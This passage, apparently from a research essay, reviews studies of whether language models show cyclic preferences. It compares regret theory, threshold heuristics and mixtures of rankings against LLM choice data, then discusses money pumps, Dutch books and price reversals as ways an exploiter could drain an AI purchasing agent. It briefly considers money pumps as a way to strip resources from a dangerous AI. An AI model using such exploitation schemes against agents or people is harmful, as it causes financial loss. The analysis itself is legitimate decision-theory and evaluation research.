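Researchers have to fit the competing models to the same choices and then score them on choices they held back. Otherwise the more flexible model has an advantage. A model with a separate parameter for every pair of options can reproduce any cycle, but it predicts nothing about a new pair. Researchers can also guard against this advantage with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each parameter.

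*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares five models of choices between a gamble and a sure amount, from expected value with one parameter to prospect theory with four, and reports the BIC for each. In all five, the choice probability depends on the difference between the two options' values, so none of them can produce a cycle. The comparison therefore cannot show whether an intransitive model would have done better.

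The choice of options matters just as much. If only 1% of triples form cycles, a ranking predicts nearly every choice, so an intransitive model can barely improve on it even if it is correct. The test needs to include options for which the two models predict different choices.

### Regret theory

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) fitted regret theory to language models' choices in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, apparently for the first time. They gave 20 language models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, presented both as gains and as losses. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. They also varied the order and the explanation requested, which made 324 questions, and each language model answered every question ten times.

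Their regret function is

Q(d) = d + κ · sgn(d) · |d|^α,

where d is the difference between two payoffs, sgn(d) is its sign, κ sets the weight of the nonlinear part and α sets its curvature. Values of α above 1 give regret aversion. A third parameter controls how closely choices follow the resulting scores. The published regret fits cover seven of the language models, plus the human participants. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual choices when the questions stated the probabilities.

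| | Prospect theory | Regret model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | −0.26 |
| People | 0.79 | −0.24 |

Prospect theory, which gives each gamble its own value, did better than the regret model in every row. It also did better when the questions listed past payoffs. For those questions, none of the regret model's correlations exceeded 0.33.

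Regret theory's poor fit to GPT-5.1's choices suggests a problem with the test, so the results may be weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. GPT-5.1 chose almost exactly like an agent that maximises expected payoff. Regret theory predicts the same choices as that agent when Q is linear, so with suitable parameters it should have predicted GPT-5.1's choices very well.

The likely cause is the way the formula pairs outcomes. It compares each payoff of one gamble with the "corresponding" payoff of the other. One question offered a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. If the formula pairs the 7 with the 4 and zero with zero, the first gamble scores 0.1 · Q(3) and the second scores 0.2 · Q(−3). The difference is 0.3 · Q(3), which is positive for every permitted κ and α. The fitted model must then predict a preference for the first gamble, although the second has the higher expected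 payoff (0.8 against 0.7). Standard regret theory would also count the cases in which one gamble pays and the other does not. With the pairing assumed here, the parameters reported for GPT-5.1 give a mean squared error of about 0.15 against a perfect maximiser of expected payoff, the same error that Ge and colleagues report for GPT-5.1 itself.

The choices are more informative than the fits of the regret model. The next table shows which prize each rule selects in the three pairs when the pairs are presented as gains. The regret column assumes separate draws, utility equal to the payoff, and the signed-square Q used earlier.

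| Options | Expected payoff | Regret aversion | Priority heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100, or 34% chance of 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% chance of 5,000, or a sure 3,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7, or 20% chance of 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The prospect-theory model fitted to GPT-5.1 reproduces its choices almost perfectly, and for these three pairs it implies the choices in the expected-payoff column. This counts against the priority heuristic and against strong regret aversion in GPT-5.1, though a nearly linear Q would also fit. Three pairs are little evidence, and they cannot show a cycle because no gamble appears in more than one pair.

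The study indicates where cycles are less likely. The language models fell into two groups. Among the best-known models, the choices of those trained to reason had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-payoff maximiser, and hardly changed with the order of the options. For conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5 and order mattered strongly. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. An agent that calculates expected payoffs and takes the higher one has a ranking, so intransitive theories have a better chance of predicting the choices of conversational models, or choices between options whose expected payoffs are equal or undefined.

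### Preference reversals in language models

Language models can also choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. As with people, this does not necessarily mean their preferences are cyclic.

Randomness complicates the comparison, because a language model usually answers each question in a fresh context. Suppose it chooses the P-bet 80% of the time but prices it above the $-bet only 30% of the time. Any way of matching the choices with the prices must then produce disagreement in at least half of the cases, so random matching cannot explain all of it. If both figures were 50%, the answers could also disagree half the time, but this might be pure noise.

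*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) measured the preferences of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, in two ways. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, with varying probabilities. In one procedure, the model made 3,000 choices in a row. After each choice, the gamble it picked stayed and a new random gamble replaced the other, so gambles it was more likely to pick tended to stay longer. In the other procedure, the model priced each gamble by giving a sure amount equivalent to it. The choices showed finer gradations of preference than the prices did, and the two sets of preferences differed markedly.

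This shows that the method of asking matters, but not that the model's preferences are cyclic. Zhu and colleagues interpret the sequence of choices using a rule equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every gamble has its own score. An agent with cyclic preferences would also spend more time on some gambles than on others, so the procedure would still produce a map.

Researchers can separate a pricing effect from a cycle by asking only for choices, as Loomes and colleagues did with people. They could infer a language model's prices from its choices between each bet and a list of sure amounts, without asking it to name a price. If those choices conflict with its direct choice between the bets, inflated prices cannot explain the conflict. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes experiments on people that compare a choice presented alone with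 the same choice in a list of similar ones.

### The priority heuristic

An agent that always followed the priority heuristic would choose in a cycle among Tversky's original gambles, and so would clearly fail weak stochastic transitivity. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, the ten Llama models failed that condition in only one of 300 tests, so none of them can have consistently followed the heuristic with its standard threshold.

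Other attribute-by-attribute rules remain possible, since a rule with a much lower or higher threshold would produce cycles only among gambles with different spacing. Tversky's participants saw probabilities such as 7/24 and 8/24 as sectors of a disc, while a language model receives them as exact numbers, so it may be less likely to treat them as equal.

The gambles in the Llama study allow a more direct test that does not depend on finding cycles. In two of the five sets, the chances of winning run from 7/24 to 11/24 as in Tversky's original gambles, but the prizes fall at different rates:

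| Chance of winning | Prize, first set | Expected value | Prize, second set | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/24 | 25.43 | 7.42 | 31.99 | 9.33 |
| 8/24 | 24.16 | 8.05 | 27.03 | 9.01 |
| 9/24 | 22.89 | 8.58 | 22.89 | 8.58 |
| 10/24 | 21.62 | 9.01 | 19.32 | 8.05 |
| 11/24 | 20.35 | 9.33 | 16.19 | 7.42 |

The priority heuristic makes the same ten predictions for both sets, because it uses only the order of the prizes and the gaps between the probabilities. An agent that maximises expected value reverses all ten of its choices between the two sets. The published analysis counts failures of transitivity and does not compare the directions of the choices, but the data should be enough for that comparison.

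### Testing for a single scale

Chawla and colleagues argue that a language model draws on several internally consistent rankings. They tested seven models with downloadable weights on four tasks. In two tasks, the models judged which joke was funnier or which person a runaway car should hit. In the other two, which have correct answers, they chose which American city has more people or which isotope has the longer half-life.

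They first tested whether a single scale could explain the choices:

1. Compute each item's average share of wins against all the others, and order the items by it.
2. In every triple x, y, z taken in that order, measure how far P(xz) falls short of the larger of P(xy) and P(yz). Strong stochastic transitivity allows no shortfall when both are at least one half.
3. Fit a rising curve that converts the gap between two items' win shares into a choice probability.
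4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from this curve and compare their average shortfall with the observed one.

The curve can take any rising shape, so the test does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. It does assume that the gap in win shares can stand in for the gap in utility, which is only approximately true.

The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and option order, and found an excess in all 28 model-task pairs. The typical excess per triple ranged from 0.092 (about nine percentage points), for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car, down to 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, so some violations are significant but tiny.

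Analyzing each option order separately does not eliminate position bias. Suppose x, y and z have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 on a logistic scale, and being listed first adds 0.9 to an option's log-odds. If the prompts always list y before z and z before x, then P(xy) is 0.52, P(yz) is 0.87 and P(xz) is 0.75. P(xz) should be at least 0.87, so an agent with a single utility scale fails the test. Pooling both orders avoids this problem if the bias is constant, but it also mixes wordings.

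### Whether one utility per option could still be enough

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of preferences can explain the violations under any noise that is independent and identical across options. They extend this conclusion to Thurstone models in general, but Thurstone models with unequal noise can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as in the earlier example. The test therefore rules out a single utility per option only if the noise is equal across options. It does not rule out the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each outcome its own variance.

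Some of the violations seem to result from uneven uncertainty. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 13.8% of triples that included Denver violated the strong condition, compared with an average of 5.7%. Unusually uncertain estimates of Denver's size would produce this pattern.

Majority choices could help separate the explanations, because a Thurstone model with unequal normal noise still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out loops in majority choices. A loop such as gpt-oss-20b's in the runaway-car question would count against that model if it is too strong to be sampling error. The paper's detailed results for separate wordings and orders cover strong stochastic transitivity but not weak.

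### Fitting several rankings

To represent several rankings, Chawla and colleagues combine up to five Bradley–Terry models:

P(xy) = Σ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))].

For each choice, the language model uses component k with probability πₖ. It then flips a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses with a probability computed from that component's scores θₖ using the logistic function σ. The coin flips account for cases where a model has no clear preference and picks at random.

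The researchers summarise the fits by computing an effective number of components. It is 2 if two components have equal weight, and about 1.4 if one has 90% of the weight and the other 10%.

| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
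| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.

The components can represent different values or different answers to a factual question. In the runaway car scenario, Gemma 4's single ranking favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The largest component in the human data, with 59% of the weight, is similar, while another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives. Gemma 3's two components match neither pattern. In the city comparisons, two of DeepSeek-R1's components rank Denver third by population, while the dominant one ranks it forty-first.

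In nine of the 28 cases the effective number of components is close to 1, although the separate tests rejected a single scale in all 28. One component cannot explain those violations because it is itself a single-scale model, and the coin flips only flatten its curve. OLMo 3 on half-lives has one component but the fifth-largest excess, 0.077. Something other than several rankings, such as unequal noise or position bias, probably contributes to these results.

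The highest component counts, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.86 for OLMo 3, are also the least certain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but became less accurate with five, the maximum it allows. The simulated data came from the mixture model itself, so they do not show how many components the method would find for an agent with cyclic preferences.

The researchers divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the choices in the held-out fifth. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin flips. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for cities and jokes. This is better evidence for the mixture than a good fit to the data used for fitting, because extra components that captured only noise would not help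 to predict new pairs.

But a mixture of rankings can predict an agent's choices better than a single scale even when the agent's preferences are not transitive. Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability 0.8. The best a Bradley–Terry model can do is predict one half for every pair, which gives a squared error of 0.09. A mixture of three equally weighted rankings can predict two thirds for each of these choices, which reduces the error to about 0.018. A model that allows cycles would fit perfectly, but the study did not include one.

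### Why two tests of mixtures disagree

Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets of moral choices fitted a mixture of rankings, which seems to contradict this result. But a Bradley–Terry model with independent noise is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random, and a coin flip is equivalent to drawing either a ranking or its reverse. Any choice probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' model can produce therefore also fit the mixture of rankings that Wasson and colleagues tested, so the conflict is not over which probabilities are allowed.

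Wasson and colleagues listed all 5,040 rankings of seven moral principles and used a computer to search for weights that reproduce a language model's 21 choice probabilities exactly, so even a near miss counts as a failure. Chawla and colleagues asked a different question, whether a mixture predicts better than a single scale. A mixture can do so even if it is slightly wrong about every pair. They could not have listed every ranking of 50 items, because there are more than 10⁶⁴ of them.

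Pooling also favours the mixture. Chawla and colleagues fitted it to choices combined over four wordings and both orders. When Wasson and colleagues pooled their own data, a mixture fitted four of the five language models. Pooling hides position bias too. If a language model always picks the first option, its choices pooled over both orders split evenly, so a single component that always flips a coin would fit them perfectly. A mixture that allows for coin flips can therefore fit behaviour that involves no ranking.

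Another difference is that Wasson and colleagues read probabilities before any reasoning, while Chawla and colleagues recorded final answers, in some cases after reasoning. Researchers could find out which difference matters by fitting the mixture separately to each wording, with an added term for position, and then running the exact test on groups of seven items from the same data.

### Cyclic preference models in AI training

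Developers already have intransitive models that could be tested against transitive ones. In the usual method of training language models on human feedback, a reward model gives each response a score and predicts people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, so it cannot represent a cycle in the feedback. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead represents each response by a list of numbers and compares two responses with a skew-symmetric function, the same mathematical form as Fishburn's SSB utility.

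In the simplest case, each response is a point on a circle, and the score of one response against another is the sine of the angle between them:

s(x, y) = sin(a(x) − a(y)).

If all the points lie within half a circle, the scores form a ranking. If three points lie at 240°, 120° and 0°, each beats the next by 0.87 and the last beats the first by the same amount. A logistic function would convert each score into a choice probability of about 0.70. More complex patterns require adding the scores from several circles.

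*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that with enough circles this method can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores. This is a weakness when comparing theories, because a model that can fit every possible pattern doesn't explain any of them. For 50 items, it could match all 1,225 pairs separately. Researchers therefore have to limit the number of circles. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) studies a version with such a limit, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. This split would be useful for studying AI agents' choices because it could show how much the cyclic part improves predictions of held-out choices.

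Cyclic feedback also changes the goal of training, because there may be no best response. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) treats training as a game between two copies of the language model, each trying to produce the response that people would prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no other strategy beats on average. For three responses in an even cycle, the equilibrium is to produce each a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on the skew-symmetric model.

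This work shows that intransitive preference models are practical, but it is not evidence that AI agents have cyclic preferences. The models describe feedback, which often comes from many people, and a group can produce cycles even when each person's ranking is consistent. A language model trained on such feedback may learn to vary its responses without having a cyclic preference among them.

Training can also make an agent's choices more consistent. Buchanan and Foster describe a penalty for triples whose log-odds do not add up, meaning that the log-odds of choosing A over C differ from the sum of those for A over B and B over C. Additivity is a stricter requirement than transitivity. An agent with log-odds of 2 for all three choices ranks the options clearly, but it is penalized because the third figure should be 4. If developers train agents this way, a single-scale model may predict their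 choices well because of the training, whether or not it does so for other language models.

### An experiment that could separate the theories

None of the transitivity tests on language models described so far fits regret theory or the priority heuristic to triples designed to produce that theory's cycles. The gambles from earlier sections would be enough for a first experiment, because the theories make different predictions about them:

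| Options | Regret aversion | Priority heuristic | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z, one shared draw | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | No preference | No preference |
| X, Y and Z, separate draws | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Tversky's gambles, separate draws | Ranking: E, D, C, B, A | Cycle: A, B, C, D, E, A | Ranking: E, D, C, B, A |
| $-bet, P-bet and sure 4, one shared draw | P-bet over $-bet, $-bet over 4, 4 over P-bet (possible) | Ranking: 4, P-bet, $-bet | Ranking: $-bet, P-bet, 4 |

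The first two rows test regret theory most clearly, because they have the same payoffs and probabilities and differ only in the statement about the draw. If a language model cycles in the predicted direction with a shared draw but not with separate draws, the difference would be hard to explain by a threshold on probabilities or a general preference for particular numbers. Reasoning models also cannot settle these choices by calculating expected value, since it is the same for all three gambles.

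The mixture-of-orders model does not predict which way a cycle will run, but it limits how strong the cycle can be. The probabilities of the three steps cannot add up to more than 2. An agent that follows a cycle 90% of the time on each step would exceed this limit, with a sum of 2.7. Weaker cycles take more data to detect. If the true sum is 2.2, a hundred answers per pair give a standard error of about 0.08, which is usually small enough to distinguish the sum from 2.

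Researchers should present every pair in both orders and in several wordings, analyse each wording separately, and let the agent reason before it answers. They should also use new amounts, since Tversky's gambles are probably in language models' training data. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers in well-known problems for this reason. Researchers could then estimate each theory's parameters from half of the triples and predict the choices in the other half. They could include a skew-symmetric model of limited size in the comparison.

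Most of an AI agent's choices are not gambles, so the experiment should also include sure options described by a few numbers, such as tasks that differ in length, difficulty and usefulness. A threshold rule, unlike a mixture of rankings, predicts that if researchers widen the gaps on the leading attribute until even neighbouring options differ by more than the threshold, the cycle will disappear and the agent will rank the options by that attribute alone.

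## Whether an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited

If an AI agent has cyclic preferences, someone may be able to profit from them. The best-known argument for this, the money pump, first appeared in Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). In its example, Mr. S. can become a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers each rank to the one just below it, because the higher title matters more to him than $500. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 matters more to him than the title. He pays his department head $25 to move from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to move from associate to full professor. The department head then offers to return him to the assistant professorship for a further payment.

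In general, take an agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and that currently holds X. It pays a small fee to swap X for Z, another to swap Z for Y, and a third to swap Y for X. It now has what it started with, minus three fees, and the exploiter can begin again. The argument has four premises:

- The agent will pay a little to get something it prefers.
- It judges each trade alone, without considering later offers.
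- Its preferences stay the same throughout.
- Someone offers it the trades.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most developed defence of the money-pump argument. He concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational, because in some possible situation they would make an otherwise rational agent pay for something it could have kept for free. His argument does not depend on how likely that situation is, and he does not claim that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects.

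The fourth premise matters much more for actual losses. An exploiter must know the agent's cycle, be able to supply the options, and reach the agent repeatedly. Finding the cycle may be easier with a language model than with a person, because the exploiter can question a publicly available model as often as necessary beforehand.

### Whether the agent will pay

The regret-averse agent described earlier, with utility equal to money and the signed-square Q, would pay up to about 0.24 for each swap among the gambles X, Y and Z. Three swaps that return it to its original gamble could therefore cost it about 0.7, over a third of each gamble's average payoff of 2.

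Other preferences may be too weak to exploit. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a post on an online forum, objects that there may be no payment small enough for the agent to accept. An exploiter could charge a dollar with some tiny probability, but would need a physical device that produces events with that probability. Gustafsson replies that an agent that strictly prefers one option to another must do so by some margin, and that the fee can be anything the agent cares about. Even if he is right, the exploiter would profit very little when the margin is tiny.

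Tests on language models rarely measure how much a model would pay to swap one option for another it prefers. Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose, but did not charge them for getting the task they preferred. A cycle in such choices might disappear once the model had to pay for each swap.

### Agents that foresee the trades

An agent that knows the whole series of offers can work backwards from the last one, using backward induction. For simplicity, suppose that only the last swap has a fee, and write X⁻ for X minus that fee. The agent prefers X⁻ to Y, and Z to X⁻.

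1. At the third offer, it would hold Y and would swap it for X⁻.
2. At the second offer, accepting Y would therefore leave it with X⁻ in the end. It prefers Z, which it would already hold, so it would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting Z means keeping Z. It prefers Z to X, so it accepts.

The agent makes one free swap and stops. Foresight therefore defeats the standard pump.

*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a pump that works even on an agent with foresight, because the exploiter is persistent. In Gustafsson's presentation, the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. If the agent holds Z and refuses Y at the second offer, it will accept Y at the third and end up with Y. Accepting Y at the second offer instead leads to X⁻, which the agent prefers, so it accepts. Refusing the first offer would also lead to Y, so the agent accepts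 all three offers and pays the fee.

This reasoning requires the agent to predict what it would do after a choice that no rational agent would make. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that an agent that had just acted irrationally would have little reason to trust its later choices. They avoid the problem with a pump in which the rational move always ends the series. In Gustafsson's version, the agent starts with X and the exploiter first offers to go away for a fee:

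| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay the fee and keep X | X⁻ | Y, through the second offer | Accept |
| Second: swap X for Y | Y | Z, through the third offer | Accept |
| Third: swap X for Z | Z | X | Accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom up. The agent would take Z at the third offer, so it would take Y at the second, and therefore it pays the fee at the first. It could have kept X for free by refusing all three offers. If a small uniform change in wealth doesn't affect the agent's preferences, a longer series of such offers can cost it over $1,000,000.

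A common reply is that the agent could resolve to refuse every offer and keep to that plan. Gustafsson answers that the agent would still prefer Z to X at the third offer, so it could keep to the plan only by acting against that preference. If adopting the plan changed the agent's preferences, that would only confirm that the original ones were a problem.

This answer is reasonable if the question is whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it doesn't show that an agent with such preferences would lose money. A developer could give an AI agent a fixed rule against paying for anything it already had for free. The agent might then keep its cyclic preferences without losing money.

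Critics also object that the money-pump argument would count ordinary rankings as irrational too, because an infinite series of offers could exploit an agent that has one. Suppose each offer adds to the agent's money, but accepting all of them means returning everything and paying a penalty. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight would not accept every offer, since it would foresee the loss. Foresight does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences in the same way.

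### Preferences that change over time

A person can repeatedly pay to switch between the same options without having cyclic preferences. A contributor to *A confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone who prefers green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap every Saturday and every Monday. This person loses money but gets the shirt they prefer each day.

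Suppose instead that the person has a ticket for a red shirt next Monday and, for that one day, prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. Before Monday, they could trade the red ticket for a yellow one, trade that for a green one, and then pay $1 to swap the green one for the original red one. They would end up with the ticket they started with and $1 less. The money pump therefore requires cyclic preferences over the same thing at the same time.

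A money pump also requires earlier trades to leave the agent's preferences unchanged. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another LessWrong post, questions whether this is realistic. An agent that remembers giving something up for free may be unwilling to buy it back. A language model can read its earlier trades within one conversation, but in a new conversation it can't unless someone supplies them.

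### When preferences depend on the menu

Some defenders of regret theory deny that pairwise cycles are irrational, a position the economist Paul Anand took in 1993. In Loomes and Sugden's extension of the theory, an option's value depends on what else is available. They argue that this version is safe from money pumps.

One simple way to extend the theory to a choice among X, Y and Z is to add up each gamble's scores against the other two. X scores +2 against Y and −2 against Z, so its total is 0, and so are the totals for Y and Z. Any other rule that treats the three equally likely states alike also gives a tie, because shifting the states along by one turns X into Y, Y into Z and Z into X. The agent is therefore indifferent when all three gambles are available together. If it already holds X and must pay a fee to switch to either of the others, X has the highest total, so the agent keeps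 it.

But the menu shrinks as the agent refuses offers. By the last offer in the table above, it can have only X or Z. If it considers only these two, it takes Z, and backward induction leads it to pay the fee at the start. It avoids the fee only if Y still affects its choice after Y is no longer available. Gustafsson regards caring about lost opportunities as irrational, like caring about sunk costs. A regret theorist can reply that people do care about what they could have had, and that their theory describes this. The disagreement is therefore about which concerns are rational, so a more clever money pump will not settle it.

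In another example, someone would rather spend a holiday at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But they would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would make them a coward. Staying at home as a coward differs from staying at home for other reasons, so these preferences don't yet form a cycle. Gustafsson then asks how the person compares mountaineering with staying at home without being a coward. If they still prefer mountaineering, they have a real cycle that an exploiter could use, but if they prefer to stay at home, they don't.

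An exploiter can benefit from a cycle without charging a fee. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) list agenda manipulation as a separate penalty of intransitive choice. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and chooses between two options and then between the winner and the third. If it starts with X and Y, it ends up with Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it ends up with X, and if it starts with Z and X, it ends up with Y. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the outcome. An agent that looks ahead may choose differently, which can change the result of each order, but an AI agent that narrows down options in pairs may not know which comparison comes next.

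### Agents that choose at random

An agent can also lose money if its preferences are transitive at every moment but change between offers. Davidson and colleagues noticed that Mr. S. might be such an agent. He makes his three choices at different times, so each could follow from a different ranking.

An agent's preferences can be a mixture of the three rankings behind Condorcet's paradox: X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, each with probability one third. If the agent draws a new ranking at every offer, it accepts each swap in the pump with probability two thirds, so an exploiter who repeats refused offers can keep the pump running. The table compares this agent with others, assuming that the fee is too small to affect any choice.

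| Agent | Chance of accepting Z for X, Y for Z, X for Y | Average offers per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences, no errors | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Cyclic preferences, 10% error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Three rankings, redrawn at every offer | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 4.5 |
| Coin flips | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 |
| Fixed ranking X, Y, Z, 10% error | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 12.2 |

Even the agent with a fixed ranking loses money, about a quarter as fast as the error-free cyclic agent. A successful money pump therefore proves that an agent has cyclic preferences only if the agent loses money faster than its error rate can explain.

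If the agent instead draws one ranking and keeps it for the whole series, it makes at most two swaps, and each gives it something it prefers. With the ranking X, Y, Z, it refuses the first swap. With Z, X, Y, it accepts Z and then stops. With Y, Z, X, it accepts Z, then Y, and then stops.

Most real agents may lie somewhere in between. If the agent redraws its ranking with probability r before each offer, and otherwise keeps the old one, then in the long run it accepts a fraction

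r(3 − r)/3

of the offers. This is two thirds when r is 1, but only about one tenth when r is 0.1, so a lap then takes about 31 offers. When redraws are rare, each one gives the exploiter about one more swap.

How quickly such an agent loses money therefore depends on how long it keeps a ranking. Tests that use a fresh context for each question cannot measure this. Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict a language model's choices better than one, but they did not establish how long a model keeps any of them. Researchers could estimate this by asking all three questions in the same context. A model that redrew its ranking for every question would sometimes choose in a cycle, which could never happen if it kept one ranking throughout.

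A shared context does not guarantee persistence, however. When Song and colleagues showed models their recent choices between gambles, the models became less consistent.

### Goldstein's argument about language models

The philosopher Simon Goldstein claims that language models are inevitably open to money pumps because of how they generate text. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, he imagines a model whose answers reflect four rankings of three actions. The ranking X > Y > Z has a probability of 40%, while Y > Z > X, Z > X > Y, and Z > Y > X have 20% each. The model then chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X with a probability of 60% each. Setting the temperature to zero would make it always output the most likely answer, so its choices would form a cycle. This would make the model easier to exploit, since it would accept every swap instead of 60% of them.

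Goldstein adds that a model that samples its answers can be money-pumped if it gives some probability to two different rankings. This seems right, but the two rankings don't always produce a cycle. If they differ only in the order of X and Y, no combination of their choices is cyclic. The model can still lose money by paying to swap X for Y and later paying to swap back.

The claim that cycles are guaranteed is too strong. If one ranking has more than half the probability, a model that outputs its most likely answer follows that ranking. Even when no ranking has a majority, a cycle arises only if the rankings conflict in a particular way. Goldstein argues that models will usually be uncertain enough for his result to apply, but leaves open how often their choices will be incoherent. Most models produced few cycles on Buchanan and Foster's easy portfolio choices.

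Goldstein also limits his argument to questions asked in separate contexts. In a single conversation, a model that has chosen X over Y and Y over Z can use those earlier choices to stay consistent and choose X over Z. He compares this to an agent that sticks to a plan. A system would be easiest to exploit if it handled each offer in a new session but paid from a shared account, such as a purchasing agent that answers every supplier's email separately. Giving it a record of past trades and a rule to check that record would make it harder to exploit.

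Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. This safeguard seems unreliable, because a system capable enough to be dangerous would probably notice that it was losing money.

### Attempts on AI agents

No published experiment appears to have offered a language model a full cycle of paid trades. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), an early study, describes a related test without trades. The researchers had a model choose between pairs of resources that would help it with a problem, searched its choices for cycles, and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove each one. This tests whether a model objects to a cycle when someone points it out, which is easier than noticing one during a series of trades.

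The closest result to a measured loss comes from a study of probability estimates. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers.

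In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the combined range. A bettor who bought bets on the separate ranges and sold a bet on the combined one would make a sure profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase a model's incoherence tenfold.

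Nobody placed these bets, and trading costs could easily exceed a profit of 0.2%. An agent can also have incoherent probabilities without having cyclic preferences, and vice versa. But the study supports part of Goldstein's argument, since answers from separate sessions can add up to a sure loss.

Inconsistent prices can also create a money pump, even when the agent ranks the items consistently. Suppose an agent will pay $10 to swap a basic hotel room for a better one and another $10 to swap that for the best, but will accept $15 to swap the best room for the basic one. An exploiter who makes these three trades gains $5. The agent's preferences over combinations of rooms and money are cyclic, even though its ranking of the rooms alone is not.

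Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested for this kind of discrepancy by comparing the price of a direct exchange with the total along a path of exchanges. Six models estimated what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce their answers. The disagreement was especially large between questions about the price of a single item and questions about an exchange of two offers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results matter most for agents that buy things on a person's behalf.

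Preference reversals offer another opportunity to exploit an agent. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* (2026) reports 25,920 separate queries to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models' choices disagreed with their prices 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Noise alone cannot explain this, since at least 27.1% disagreement remains at the highest settings however the choices and prices are matched. The models most often chose the safer P-bet but put a higher price on the riskier $-bet.

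An exploiter could try to sell such a model the $-bet at its stated price, swap it for the P-bet, and buy the P-bet back for less. But the models named selling prices and might not have been willing to buy at them. The queries also shared no context, and a model with access to its earlier answers might have refused one of the trades.

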